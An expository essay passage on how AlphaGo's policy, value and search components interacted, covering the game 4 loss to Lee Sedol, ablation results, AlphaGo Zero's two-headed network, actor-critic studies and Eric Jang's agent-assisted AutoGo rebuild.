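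The film, released a year later, is weaker evidence than the tweets of when the forecast fell, because an edited film may not preserve the intervals between events. In it, somebody in the control room remarks on the sharpest drop in win rate so far, apparently almost straight after the wedge. Later a voice puts the figure at about 45 percent, and shortly before the end another reads out 18.2. Lee won by resignation after 180 moves, according to *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016), a log of the match. According to the 2016 paper, AlphaGo resigns at a 10 percent chance of winning, so either the estimate fell further after somebody read out 18.2 or DeepMind had raised the threshold.

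After the wedge, AlphaGo played a string of moves that baffled the commentators, one of whom asked whether the operator had misclicked. Hall quotes Mile Gu, an assistant professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, who explained that a program that maximises its chance of winning gains nothing by losing respectably. Once all the sensible moves are unlikely to win, it turns to moves that would reverse the game unless the opponent finds exactly the right reply.

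Gu's explanation fits what the team had told the commentators, that AlphaGo maximizes its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. If Gu is right, knowing how the parts combine is enough to explain moves that looked like a malfunction. But a search that examines the opponent's best replies should not choose moves that work only if Lee misses an obvious one. The explanation also covers only the moves after the forecast fell. It does not cover move 79, when the forecast was still around 70 percent and AlphaGo had no need to gamble.

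### Why did AlphaGo play move 79?

After the game, the team looked up the prior for Lee's wedge. It was 0.007 percent, or about 1 in 14,000, according to the film, and 1 in 10,000 according to Google's post. This suggests that the search had hardly explored the wedge because the policy network gave it such a low probability. That may explain why AlphaGo left itself open to the wedge, but it does not explain the bad reply, because by then the stone was on the board and the search had to start from that position.

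Go players tried to connect the two in a forum thread the same month. Uberdude, a British amateur 4-dan, pointed out that this kind of search can reuse work from earlier turns. AlphaGo would have had plenty of earlier analysis for an expected move but almost none for the wedge, so its usual thinking time would have produced a much weaker search than normal. Another poster, yoyoma, replied with a chart showing that AlphaGo had spent its usual minute or so on move 79 and longer on move 87. Since the forecast stayed high until move 87, yoyoma thought it very unlikely that more time on move 79 would have helped. Neither had access to the program, so they couldn't test this by running the search for longer.

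It is unclear which judgement was wrong. Solomon argued in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* that Black had a stronger reply, one point away from the move AlphaGo chose, and that Lee would have come out worse after it. The position was hard enough that An Younggil, a professional following the game, said he had not seen this reply. If that reply would have kept Black ahead, the 70 percent forecast may have been about right and AlphaGo picked the wrong move. But a team member argues in the film that a program which cannot convert its lead "wasn't actually winning". On that view, the forecast was already wrong before Lee played the wedge. Hassabis called move 79 the mistake in his tweet, which fits better with Solomon's account.

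Lee and Park report in *Q&As 'I'll never exchange this win for anything in the world'* that Hassabis told the press conference after the game that the team was "not sure what happened yet" and would go through the statistics back in Britain. Aja Huang, the lead programmer, who had placed AlphaGo's stones on the board during the match, gave the team's fullest diagnosis three and a half months later, in a talk at Leiden University on 29 June. The forum user wineandgolover, who had not attended, passed on the news in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, and yoyoma then watched the video and copied out the slide.

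The slide offers three possible causes, none of them as a finding:

- a *horizon effect*, in which the right answer lay too deep in the search tree;
- a weakness in the value network;
- too few similar positions in the training set.

The first and second have question marks, and the third reads like a reason for the second. The slide then says the latest version has fixed the problem anyway.

A search suffers from a horizon effect when it stops just short of the moves that would change its evaluation. According to the film, AlphaGo's longest lines usually reached 50 or 60 moves ahead, but at the point of the mistake the control room found one that reached 95. That length is only weak evidence against a horizon effect, because a program can follow one variation for 95 moves and still miss a crucial branch near the start. Robert Jasiek, the writer on Go theory, complained in the forum that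 AlphaGo's search samples lines of play and leaves gaps, whereas a careful player would check every reply that mattered.

The search and value-network explanations also overlap. An answer is too deep for the search only if the value network misjudges the positions that come before it. A better network would have detected the danger in those positions, and a longer search would have reached the answer itself. The third suggestion may involve the policy too. If the policies that played the value network's training games almost never chose moves like Lee's wedge, the training data would have included few positions that follow one. A blind spot in the policy could then have caused one in the value network, and the search would have relied on both.

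DeepMind could have distinguished these possibilities by making the kind of record it published for the Fan Hui game, once for the position after AlphaGo's reply and once for the position after the better reply. Running the same search for ten times as long would test for the horizon effect, and putting a newer value network into the old search would test the network. There is no such comparison in Hassabis's tweets, the film or yoyoma's notes on the talk. Hassabis attributes the 70 percent figure to the value network but does not say whether it is the network's forecast for the position on the board or an average over the search, and the two could indicate different faults.

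The repair does not show which part failed either. From the talk, yoyoma gathered that DeepMind had mostly done more training and that AlphaGo now answered the wedge correctly. Unlike with the value network's overfitting, the team compared one whole program with a later one, so the correct answer could have come from a better policy, a better value network or both. The records narrowed the search for a cause by showing that the fault was present several moves before the forecast fell and that the policy had rated Lee's move as extremely unlikely. But nothing the team said publicly from those records established which part failed.

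### Silver's holes

Game 5 shows another limit of these outputs. The value output estimates who is likely to win, but it doesn't indicate when that estimate should be ignored. Early in the game, AlphaGo played a move that one commentator compared to the mistake in game 4, and the team became convinced that a second delusion had begun. The forecast favoured AlphaGo throughout. The people in the control room had the same readings as two days before, but this time they didn't believe them, and they were wrong, because AlphaGo won. Silver concluded that designers should trust a system whose judgement exceeds their own, but anyone who trusted the 70 percent forecast in game 4 would have been misled.

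Silver's explanation of the delusions is broader than the one on Huang's slide. At the press conference he said that AlphaGo had learned for itself and so might have "holes in its knowledge", which it took a player like Lee to expose. In 2020 he attributed the errors to the human games that training began with, the nature of the search, and the learning algorithm. His remedy for all of them was to have the program keep playing against itself, so that it would sometimes reach a position it misjudged, lose from there, and adjust its forecast. This reasoning led him to a program that starts from random play. That program, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games and beat an earlier AlphaGo 100 games to nil.

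Hsu writes that DeepMind invented AlphaZero, the version that plays several games, partly to eliminate the holes. Silver also wanted to know whether a program could learn the game with no human knowledge. Game 4 cannot have been the origin of the idea, because Silver says he had it on his honeymoon, before the match.

Silver's method, which DeepMind pursued, corrects errors without anyone needing to know which part they came from. The argument for modular design, by contrast, relies on developers finding the faulty part before they fix it.

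His interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether closing one hole might open another. Silver said that it does, but that in two-player games a program able to store every position separately is guaranteed to reach perfect play eventually. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, so no computer could store them all. A network has to judge most positions by their similarity to others, so correcting its forecast for one position can upset its forecasts for others. A score of 100 to 0 doesn't show that the holes are gone either, because the loser may never have steered the game towards them. KataGo, a later and stronger program, lost to opponents trained to do that. In Leiden, someone had asked Huang how many more holes like the one in game 4 AlphaGo's network contained, but yoyoma's notes include only the question and no answer.

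## How independent AlphaGo's parts were: removing them and merging them

If AlphaGo's parts were independent, each would add a fixed amount of strength, whatever else the program contained. Before the match with Lee Sedol, Silver and colleagues ran a relevant experiment called an *ablation*, in which researchers remove a part of a system and measure what changes. They built versions of the 2016 program with parts missing and rated them in a tournament. Every version had five seconds per move on the same kind of machine, with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors.

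### Removing parts

| Parts in use | Source of the priors | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and rollouts | Policy network | 2,890 |
| Policy network and rollouts | Policy network | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | Policy network | 2,177 |
| Value network and rollouts | Simpler policy | 2,077 |
| Value network | Simpler policy | 1,655 |
| Policy network, without search | None needed | 1,517 |
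| Rollouts | Simpler policy | 1,457 |

The search needs priors, so the versions that searched without the policy network kept the pattern-based policy that normally supplies temporary ones. The table therefore shows how much the policy network adds over a substitute that takes little compute. The search also needs a way to evaluate positions, so the version with neither the value network nor rollouts does not search.

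How much each part adds to AlphaGo's strength depends on which other parts are present. The value network adds 474 Elo points to a program that has the policy network and rollouts, but 620 to one that has only rollouts. Rollouts add 713 points to a program that has both networks, but 422 to one that has only the value network. The policy network adds 522 points when the program evaluates positions with the value network alone, 959 when it uses rollouts alone, and 813 when it uses both.

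Which of the two evaluation methods works better alone depends on the policy. Rollouts are better by 239 points with the policy network, but the value network is better by 198 points with the simpler policy.

One possible reason is that a single rollout returns only a win or a loss, so the search needs many visits to discover that a move is bad. The value network can give a bad move a poor forecast on the first visit. A program that relies on rollouts therefore benefits more from a policy that keeps bad moves out of the search. This is a guess based on how the parts work, and the tournament did not test it.

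When DeepMind removed one network, it also gave that network's graphics processors to the other. The full program used two for the policy network and six for the value network, while the version without a value network used all eight for the policy network. The 474 points therefore measure how much more the value network adds than the policy network could gain from the same processors. That gain was probably small. In a separate test with two seconds per move, cutting the full program from eight graphics processors to four lowered its rating by only 40 points, although cutting it to one lowered it by 709.

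The Elo ratings also need to be read with care, because each one reduces all of a program's results to a single number, and some results don't fit. The policy network without search is rated 560 points below the version with the value network and rollouts, so it should win about 4 percent of their games, but it won 48 percent. Some pairings also had few games. The value network alone beat rollouts alone 78 percent of the time, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 45 to 94 percent, so the reversal in the ranking is less certain than it appears from the ratings. The large drop from removing rollouts is much more certain, since the full program won 99 percent of its games against the version without them.

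### Better parts in worse programs

Improving a part did not reliably improve the program. Without search, the policy network trained by self-play was stronger than the one trained on human games, but it was worse at guiding the search. Its games did, however, produce the better value network.

Speed caused the other failure. Silver and colleagues compared policy networks of different sizes, measured by filters per layer, and also tried averaging the largest network's predictions over several rotations and reflections of the board. The last two columns give results against the network AlphaGo used in matches, which has 192 filters per layer.

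| Filters | Orientations averaged | Expert moves predicted | Time per evaluation | Wins without search | Wins inside AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 54.6% | 2.8 ms | 36% | 53% |
| 192 | 1 | 55.4% | 4.8 ms | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 1 | 55.9% | 7.1 ms | 67% | 55% |
| 256 | 2 | 56.5% | 13.9 ms | 67% | 38% |
| 256 | 4 | 56.9% | 27.6 ms | 69% | 14% |
| 256 | 8 | 57.0% | 55.3 ms | 69% | 5% |

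Accuracy rises in every row, but the network wins far fewer games inside AlphaGo as the averaging slows it down. The smallest network lost almost two thirds of its games without search, yet inside AlphaGo it did about as well as the match network because it was faster.

The averaging was also partly redundant, because the search's random choice of orientations already gave it some of the same benefit for free.

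These results weaken the argument for testing parts separately, because DeepMind had to run the whole program to find out that speed mattered more than correctly predicting one more move in a hundred.

### AlphaGo Zero's single network

DeepMind then made the parts more dependent on each other. The version that beat Lee Sedol trained its value network on fast games played by the whole program, including search, while the version in the 2016 paper had used games played by the policy alone. AlphaGo Zero went much further. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes it as using a single network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions, with no rollouts. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) counts this as one network in place of three, since the fast rollout policy was also removed.

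The network's input is 17 board-sized grids. Eight show the current player's stones now and on each of the last seven turns, eight show the opponent's, and one shows whose turn it is. The grids pass through 39 shared layers in the smaller version of the program and 79 in the larger. Most of these layers form *residual* blocks, which add their result to their input instead of replacing it. The network then splits into two *heads*, or output branches. The policy head has two layers and gives a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing. The value head has three layers and gives a forecast between −1 and +1. The two heads therefore share 39 of the 44 layers in the smaller version.

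AlphaGo Zero starts with random parameters and plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. For each position the software records two things: π, the probabilities that the search gives the moves, based on how often it visited them, and z, the eventual result for the player to move. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

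where p is the policy head's probabilities and v is the value head's forecast.

If the value head gives a position +0.4 and the player goes on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. If the player loses, it is 1.96. If the search gave three moves 60, 30 and 10 percent and the policy head gave them 50, 30 and 20, the second term is about 0.94. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.90 if the policy head matched the search exactly. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the parameters, multiplied by c (0.0001). It discourages large parameters, which helps prevent overfitting.

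Both errors change the shared layers, so an adjustment that improves the forecast can also alter the move probabilities. The policy now learns to predict which moves the search explores most, rather than which moves humans play. This target is much closer to its role of guiding the search. The search usually finds better moves than the policy head alone, so copying it improves the network, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

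The two judgements still have separate targets, but producing either target requires the whole system. The search that produces π uses both heads, and z comes from games in which that search chose every move.

### What merging the networks did

To find out how much the new architecture mattered, Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same two million games from an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero. Two designs had separate policy and value networks, and two had a single network with two heads. Within each pair, one used AlphaGo's older kind of layers and the other used residual blocks. All four were trained with the same loss function, and each played using AlphaGo Zero's search at five seconds per move.

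Residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the networks added about another 600. With a 600-point gap, the stronger side wins about 97 percent of games. Merging also reduced the value error, but made the network slightly less accurate at predicting professional players' moves.

That last result doesn't necessarily mean that the policy got worse. After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0 percent of professional moves, compared with 54.3 percent for the same kind of network trained on human games. Yet the self-taught program had overtaken the human-trained one in playing strength within a day.

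Silver and colleagues attribute part of the gain from merging to efficiency, since one network can do the work of two in less time. They think the more important reason is that having two objectives "regularises the network to a common representation that supports multiple use cases". In other words, the shared layers have to find features that help with both judgements, which leaves less room for features that only fit chance patterns in the training data.

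The playing-strength comparison cannot separate these explanations, because the merged networks were faster and had the same thinking time. The 2016 hardware tests make it doubtful that speed accounts for all 600 points. Halving the graphics processors from eight to four lowered the 2016 program's rating by 40 points, and halving them again lowered it by another 112. But that program could also rely on rollouts, so the comparison is only rough.

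Better evidence for the shared-features explanation is that a two-headed network hardly overfitted to human games, whereas AlphaGo's first value network had. The first network had a gap of 0.18 between its training and test errors. The two-headed network, which DeepMind trained in 2017 on games from the same server, had errors of 0.177 in training and 0.185 in testing. The 2017 paper plots errors on a scale a quarter as large, which makes the levels hard to compare across papers, but even a quarter of the old gap would be about 0.045, compared with the new gap of 0.008.

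However, DeepMind merged the networks and, at the same time, gave the value error only a hundredth of the weight of the policy error. Either change could have prevented the memorising.

Merging the policy and value networks also removed some of the modularity that Parnas described. An engineer can still replace the whole network without changing the search, but retraining the value judgement now changes the policy too, unless the engineer freezes the shared layers.

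### Two heads that contradict each other

The policy and value heads share the same 39 layers, but they can still disagree. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* that nothing in the loss requires the two heads to agree. Each head has its own error term, and no term penalises a policy that picks a winning move while the value head predicts a loss.

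They looked for such contradictions in AlphaZero, which succeeded AlphaGo Zero and could learn several games, by training small versions on games with known solutions. In tic-tac-toe, they could check every legal position. The value head was badly wrong in some positions, mostly ones it had rarely or never seen in training, and in some of these the policy head still chose the winning move. The errors didn't show in the program's results because it played optimally when it used search.

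Grupen and colleagues also trained a program that started its games from random positions, so that its training covered the whole of tic-tac-toe. Its forecasts were almost perfect, but by their measure its heads still disagreed a great deal. To reduce the disagreement, they made the program choose some of its training moves using only the value head, looking one move ahead. Together with extra training on rotated and reflected boards, this reduced disagreement by 76 percent in a set of difficult positions from four-by-four tic-tac-toe.

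Their measure probably overstates the disagreement. It turns the value forecasts after each move into probabilities and compares these with the policy's. Because forecasts lie between −1 and +1, the conversion can make the best move at most about 7.4 times as likely as the worst. In a Connect Four position with one winning move and six losing ones, the value-based probability of the winning move is only 55 percent even if both heads are perfectly right. The measure then gives a disagreement of about 0.59, where zero means none. The average for the difficult Connect Four positions was 0.975 before the remedy and 0.425 after it. The positions where one head picks a win and the other forecasts a loss are much better evidence of disagreement.

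Because the heads of a merged network still estimate different things, someone trying to understand the network can compare them, which can expose an error that neither would reveal alone. But the heads can share nearly all their layers and still not produce one coherent judgement.

### Does built-in structure get outgrown?

AlphaGo Zero had much less human help than AlphaGo and was much stronger, which seems to support a general objection to designing learning systems in parts. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from seventy years of AI research that methods that can use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He warns against "building in how we think we think" because built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but later holds back progress. In Go, for example, programmers made enormous efforts to use human knowledge in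 place of search, and these proved irrelevant or worse once programs could search on a large scale.

Asking which moves deserve attention and who is winning closely matches how Go players believe they think. If the objection applies here, later versions should eventually have dropped policy and value, as they dropped the human games.

For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind discarded the human games, the ladder calculations among the inputs, and the rollouts. According to Silver and colleagues, the knowledge of Go that remains is the rules and a scoring method, the shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference. The program also kept its separate policy and value outputs and its hand-written search, which they treat as general methods. Search raised the fully trained network's rating from 3,055, when it just played its most probable move, to 5,185.

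An intermediate program gives some idea of how much the discarded knowledge had limited AlphaGo. AlphaGo Master used AlphaGo Zero's architecture and training method, but started from human games and kept the hand-made inputs and the rollouts. Its rating was 4,858, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo therefore gained 1,119 points while it still used human knowledge and another 327 when that knowledge was removed. This division is rough because the programs may also differ in size and length of training, but the larger gain came from better methods of learning.

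Sutton's essay also partly supports AlphaGo's design. He names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and he credits part of the success in Go to learning a value function through self-play. He argues that researchers should build in methods that can discover things for themselves. A value function fits this advice because it estimates who is winning, which applies to any two-player game, and it learns how to do this for Go through training. His objection to building in human knowledge is stronger against parts that represent things specific to Go, such as territory or living groups, because the designer has then decided in advance what to base a good judgement on.

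Recent work suggests that the search is easier to remove than the division into policy and value, at least during training. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs for five board games without tree search. Their network outputs a policy and, for every move, an *action value*, which is a forecast of the result of choosing that move. A formula then raises the probability of moves with high action values, while limiting how far the policy can shift at once and keeping it from settling on a single move.

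On a 9-by-9 Go board, this program won 89 percent of games against a fixed opponent after 800 million simulated moves. AlphaZero needed about four times as many to do as well. Using tree search during play still made the trained program stronger. Ota and colleagues studied efficiency, and they caution that AlphaZero might still perform better with thousands of graphics processors.

They also tested how much of the division their program needed. One version had a single head whose output served as both policy and action value. Another had two completely separate networks. These are the win rates against the same fixed opponent, by millions of simulated moves in training:

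| Design | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, one head | 3% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| One network, two heads | 53% | 80% | 85% | 89% |
| Two networks | 61% | 85% | 87% | 89% |

Merging the outputs ruined the program, even though the best move is by definition the one with the highest true action value. The layers before the outputs could be merged without lasting harm, which halved the computation. For the same computing time, the network with merged layers was ahead, with 80 percent against 61 percent and later 89 percent against 85 percent.

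This fits only half of DeepMind's explanation for AlphaGo Zero, because the two-headed network's only advantage was speed. If shared layers learn better features, it should also have done better for the same number of moves, but it did slightly worse until the end. The experiments differ in several ways that might explain this, including board size. DeepMind also trained its four networks on a fixed set of games, where overfitting is a greater risk than when a program keeps generating new games.

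### What separate networks come to represent

By the time *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) appeared, Go programs normally used one network with two heads, one for the policy and one for the value. In other areas of reinforcement learning, researchers usually call the policy the *actor* and the value the *critic*, and they have often found that separate networks work better.

*Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020) explains that sharing a network between policy and value lets each use features learned for the other, but training for one can interfere with training for the other. Its method, of the same name, tries to avoid this trade-off by training in two phases. As *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it, the policy and value networks first train separately. The policy network then also learns to predict value through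 an extra head, while a penalty keeps its choice of actions from changing.

Interference between policy and value learning is still a concern. A survey, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), explains that if the critic's error dominates, the shared layers may become good at predicting value but poor at improving the policy. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) uses separate networks because predicting a result depends on fine details of the particular task, and a policy that relies on those details fails on new tasks.

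*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) examines what the actor and critic networks contain when they are separate. Its example is a program that inspects items on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. The actor only needs information about whether the current item is defective, while the critic needs the number of items left because it forecasts all future reward. An actor that received only the critic's information could do no better than reject everything.

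They then measured this in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels. The figures show how much more or less information each separate network's internal activity carried than a shared network's did.

| Information | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the program is playing | −20% | +35% |
| How much reward is still to come | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the program took between two successive moments | +23% | −48% |
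| Whether two moments are successive | −96% | +324% |

The actor lost almost all information about how one moment leads to the next, while the critic gained a great deal of it. The critic also became better at recognising individual levels, which helps it predict reward. But an actor with the same information can memorise solutions to its training levels and fail on new ones.

Garcin and colleagues argue from this that a shared network generally cannot be optimal for both judgements. Their definition of "optimal" is demanding: the representation must be the most compressed one that still allows the best performance. In the assembly-line example, a network that recorded both the defect and the number of items left could serve both heads perfectly. It would fail to meet the definition only because it stored more than either head needs. Their experiment provides stronger evidence, since separate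 networks outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

Go may differ because it has no levels. Every game starts from the same empty board, so the critic's detailed knowledge should harm the policy less. But AlphaGo's first value network memorised which human game a position came from, which is much like recognising a level. The merged network avoided this. Its training gave the value error a hundredth of the policy error's weight, so the policy probably shaped most of the shared features. The survey's account of interference suggests that whether sharing helps or harms may depend on which objective has more influence over the shared layers.

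The most surprising figure in the table is the actor's 37 percent gain in information about future reward. The actor was not trained to predict reward, and it shared no layers with the critic. The critic influenced it only by providing forecasts that served as a baseline for judging the actor's choices. Garcin and colleagues considered whether the actor had become better at extracting this information or its observations had contained more of it.

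The measurements favour the second explanation. The actor extracted about the same share of the available information as before, but the critic's influence had led it to situations that contained more information about future reward. This bias in the training data generally made performance worse, although separate networks still did better overall. AlphaGo's supposedly separate networks were linked in a similar way in their second training run, when the value network's forecast became the baseline for the self-play policy.

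## Building and debugging a learning system part by part

DeepMind discovered that its first value network had memorised games by measuring that network's error separately. Eric Jang also checked parts separately when he rebuilt AlphaGo, as he explained in his May 2026 interview with Patel. Those checks missed some faults, so his rebuild also shows the limits of this method.

Jang's program, AutoGo, has the same basic design as AlphaGo Zero: one network with a policy head and a value head, and a tree search without rollouts. He had about $10,000 of donated computing time and spent roughly $4,000 of it on exploration and $3,000 on the final training run. His preliminary figure for AutoGo is 3,000 processor-hours, compared with 12,000 for KataGo in 2020 and 464,000 for AlphaGo Zero.

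Modular design explains little of that saving. Processors are much faster now, and AutoGo trained against KataGo, while AlphaGo Zero had no strong opponent to learn from. AutoGo won 80 of 104 games against one version of KataGo, but this isn't good evidence of general strength, because Jang had trained it specifically to beat KataGo models.

### Checks before search

Jang didn't know how to play Go when he started. He spent some of the first week learning because someone who knows the rules can spot bugs easily, as he explains on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He began with an existing game engine and later had an AI model write a faster one, so he needed to be able to tell whether its rules were right.

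His next step is to train the network on games by strong players, human or machine. The policy learns to predict the winners' moves, and the value learns to predict the results of all the games. The network then plays without any search. According to Jang, a network with about ten layers and fewer than three million parameters is enough to beat most people. If it plays badly, the fault must be in the rules, the data or the network, because no search code has run yet. Once search is added, bad play has many more possible causes.

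A simple check of the value head is that its forecast for an almost empty board should be close to 50 percent, since similar openings lead to wins and losses about equally often. Forecasts should then move towards a win or a loss as the game goes on. The middle of the game is the hardest part to learn.

Jang wants good forecasts before he spends much computing time on search, because he sees little point in searching on "garbage value predictions". The training data can come from human games or from games that an open-source program plays against itself. Jang says that even 50,000 random games on a 9-by-9 board teach a fairly good value function, because nearly finished positions are easy to score and random play produces plenty of realistic ones. A network that can handle both board sizes carries much of what it learns over to the full board. He says this worked in his own program, but he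 hasn't published a controlled comparison.

### When more search makes play worse

Search usually improves on the policy, but Jang describes how it can instead produce worse moves. Programs that train by self-play often resign once their estimated chance of winning is low. If nearly all the games end this way, the training data gradually loses its examples of late positions, and the value head becomes worse at evaluating them. The search still reaches such positions, and it passes the value head's bad forecasts back up the tree.

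Suppose the policy gives a good move A a prior of 0.60 and a bad move B a prior of 0.10. The correct values are +0.3 for A and −0.5 for B, but the value head wrongly forecasts +0.5 for the positions after B. With the 2016 search formula, and ignoring all other moves, the visits divide like this:

| Total visits | Visits to A | Visits to B | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 25 | A |
| 1,000 | 417 | 583 | B |

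The prior is strong enough to offset the bad forecast at 100 visits, but not at 1,000. A developer who saw only the finished program would find that it played worse with more search time, and would probably suspect the search code. A developer who can inspect the parts can trace the problem to the value head by comparing the search's choice with the raw policy's choice and then checking the forecasts.

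Jang's remedy is to forbid resignation in about 10 percent of games so that the training data always includes some real endings. He suspects that AlphaGo's rollouts served a similar purpose by tying its estimates to finished games. Besides bad forecasts, another possible cause is running too few simulations, which can let chance lead the search away from a good policy.

Jang treats disagreement between the heads as a warning. When the policy head strongly recommends a move that the value head rates poorly, he thinks something is "fundamentally wrong" between them. The disagreement alone doesn't show which head is wrong, and in the resignation example the policy is the one to trust. Disagreement can also be harmless in practice. Grupen and colleagues found plenty of it in a tic-tac-toe program that played perfectly when it used search.

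The warning can also disappear while the fault remains. AlphaGo Zero's policy head learns to copy the search, so if bad forecasts lead the search to favor move B, the policy head learns to prefer B in the next round of training, and the two heads then agree even though both are wrong. Developers therefore have the best chance of tracing such a fault if they compare the heads early and keep older versions of the network.

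Anyone can make some of these comparisons on AutoGo's website. For each of the top moves, its teacher mode can show the prior, the forecast before search and the estimate after it, much as DeepMind's diagrams of the Fan Hui position did. Even when the forecast and the estimate agree closely, both may be wrong, because they come from the same value head, which may make the same mistake throughout the tree.

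### A fault in the scoring rule

When two people finish a game of Go, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. A computer can't rely on agreement, so Go programs usually train under Tromp–Taylor rules, which count every stone still on the board as alive. If Black has surrounded a few white stones but hasn't captured them, White still gets points for them. The two methods give the same winner if the players play until every dead stone is gone, but they can differ if the game stops earlier.

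In *AutoGo*, the notes that accompany his code, Jang reports that his best model plays reasonably well but doesn't properly distinguish living groups from dead ones. He blames training under Tromp–Taylor rules. When people play the program online, it scores their games by Chinese rules, with dead stones removed.

If Jang is right about the cause, testing the value head would not necessarily reveal the problem. The head could predict results under the training rule very accurately, and it would then do well on test positions scored by the same rule. The policy and the search could also work as intended. The fault would be in the target the developer gave them. To find it, someone would have to notice the program misjudging groups in real games and know enough about Go to recognise the mistake.

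Jang made a related mistake with scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data or computing power. He started plotting them while the code that produced training targets from the search still had bugs, and the plots looked fine. He now advises getting a system to work before studying it, because a network that learns steadily from bad data can also produce a smooth curve.

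### What coding agents could do

Jang did most of this work with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Anthropic AI models that can write and run code. He ran more than 200 experiments in about four months. Around two dozen of them, run over five days around New Year, tested the search, for example by playing it against the raw policy and by comparing two versions of the search code.

Jang found the models very good at improving a number he had chosen, such as the network's prediction error on a fixed set of games. Beyond adjusting settings, a model might detect that one layer was barely learning, rewrite it, and add a new way of varying the training data. Given a description of a graph, the models could also run all the experiments needed for it and write a report with possible explanations.

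They were much weaker at choosing the next experiment or recognising that a whole line of work was a dead end. Jang often had to notice for himself that two results conflicted, but once he asked about the conflict, Claude could usually find the bug. He expected that stronger models might soon lack this weakness, and several have come out since.

This division of work suits a system with separately tested parts, because each test gives an agent something definite to improve. But it depends heavily on choosing the right tests. An agent that reduces the value head's error under the wrong scoring rule will improve the score without fixing the program's real fault.

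In his notes, Jang also recommends separating the stages of training in time. His program collects games, then trains, then collects again. Running both at once is faster, but it makes it much harder to work out which games or which version of the network caused training to become unstable. He also found it useful to have Claude run the training loop one round at a time and stop to comment whenever a round looked unstable.

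Improvements can interact too. Patel had heard that at some AI companies, combining ideas that worked separately had caused a large training run to fail. Jang suspects that many tricks for faster training overlap, so using them together helps less than the sum of their separate benefits. For instance, he found that some of KataGo's extra training targets became unnecessary once a program started from strong opponents.

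### Tasks that fail as a whole

Jang divided his work mainly to find bugs, but dividing a task can also determine whether a network learns it at all. *Knowledge Matters* (2013), by Çağlar Gülçehre and Yoshua Bengio, gives an example. Each image was 64 by 64 black or white pixels and contained three small shapes, like Tetris pieces but made of five squares. The shapes varied in position, size and rotation, and the task was to tell whether all three were the same shape or one was different.

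Gülçehre and Bengio tried many learning methods on the complete task, including neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines, and none did better than guessing. They then divided a network in two. The first part learned to identify which shape, if any, was at each location, and the second used those outputs to determine whether the shapes matched. With a few tens of thousands of training images, the divided network learned the task perfectly.

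Besides having a different structure, the divided network had far more information to learn from, because someone had supplied the correct shape for each location. The original task gave only one yes-or-no answer per image. Gülçehre and Bengio attribute the failure of undivided training to the difficulty of learning two complicated, interdependent functions at once. Their result therefore supports dividing a task when training targets for the parts are available, but it doesn't show that dividing the network is enough by itself.

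A simpler task from *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah, makes the reason easier to see. Each example was a set of k small images, each containing one straight line. A line counted as +1 if it leaned one way and −1 if it leaned the other. The correct answer for the set was the product of these numbers, so changing the direction of any single line reversed the answer.

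One experiment used a network to judge the direction of each line and a second network to combine the judgements. In end-to-end training, both networks learned only from the final answer. In divided training, the first network also learned from the correct direction of each line. Divided training succeeded within 2,500 steps, while end-to-end training failed on sets of three or more images even with 20,000 steps.

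Suppose the first network judges each line correctly 55 percent of the time. Its judgements then have a correlation of 0.55 − 0.45, or 0.1, with the truth. If its errors on different images are independent, the product of four judgements has a correlation of only 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, with the final answer, so the system is right 50.005 percent of the time.

Now suppose training slightly improves the judgement of one line, raising its correlation by a small amount δ. If the network has the correct direction for that line, the improvement shows up in full. If it has only the final answer, the improvement is multiplied by the correlations of the other three judgements:

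0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × δ = 0.001δ

The gradient, which the training software uses to adjust each parameter, shrinks in the same way. The software estimates the gradient from a limited number of examples, so the estimate always has some random error, and this error doesn't shrink by a factor of a thousand. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured the ratio of signal to noise and found that it became extremely small for end-to-end training as k increased.

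They also proved a more general version of this for *parity* rules. Each parity rule depends on whether a particular subset of d yes-or-no inputs contains an odd or even number of yeses, so there are 2ᵈ possible rules. The squared size of the part of the gradient that depends on which rule is correct, averaged over all the rules, is at most G²/2ᵈ, where G² limits how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. With 30 inputs, 2ᵈ is more than a billion, so the gradient is almost the same whichever rule the network is supposed to learn.

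Simon's burglar faces the same problem when the lock's dials don't click. But the difficulty is mainly at the start of training. Once the first network judges 95 percent of lines correctly, each correlation is 0.9, and the multiplier for four images is 0.9³, or about 0.73. The final answer alone would then be a good training signal, so developers could train the parts separately at first and then train the whole system together.

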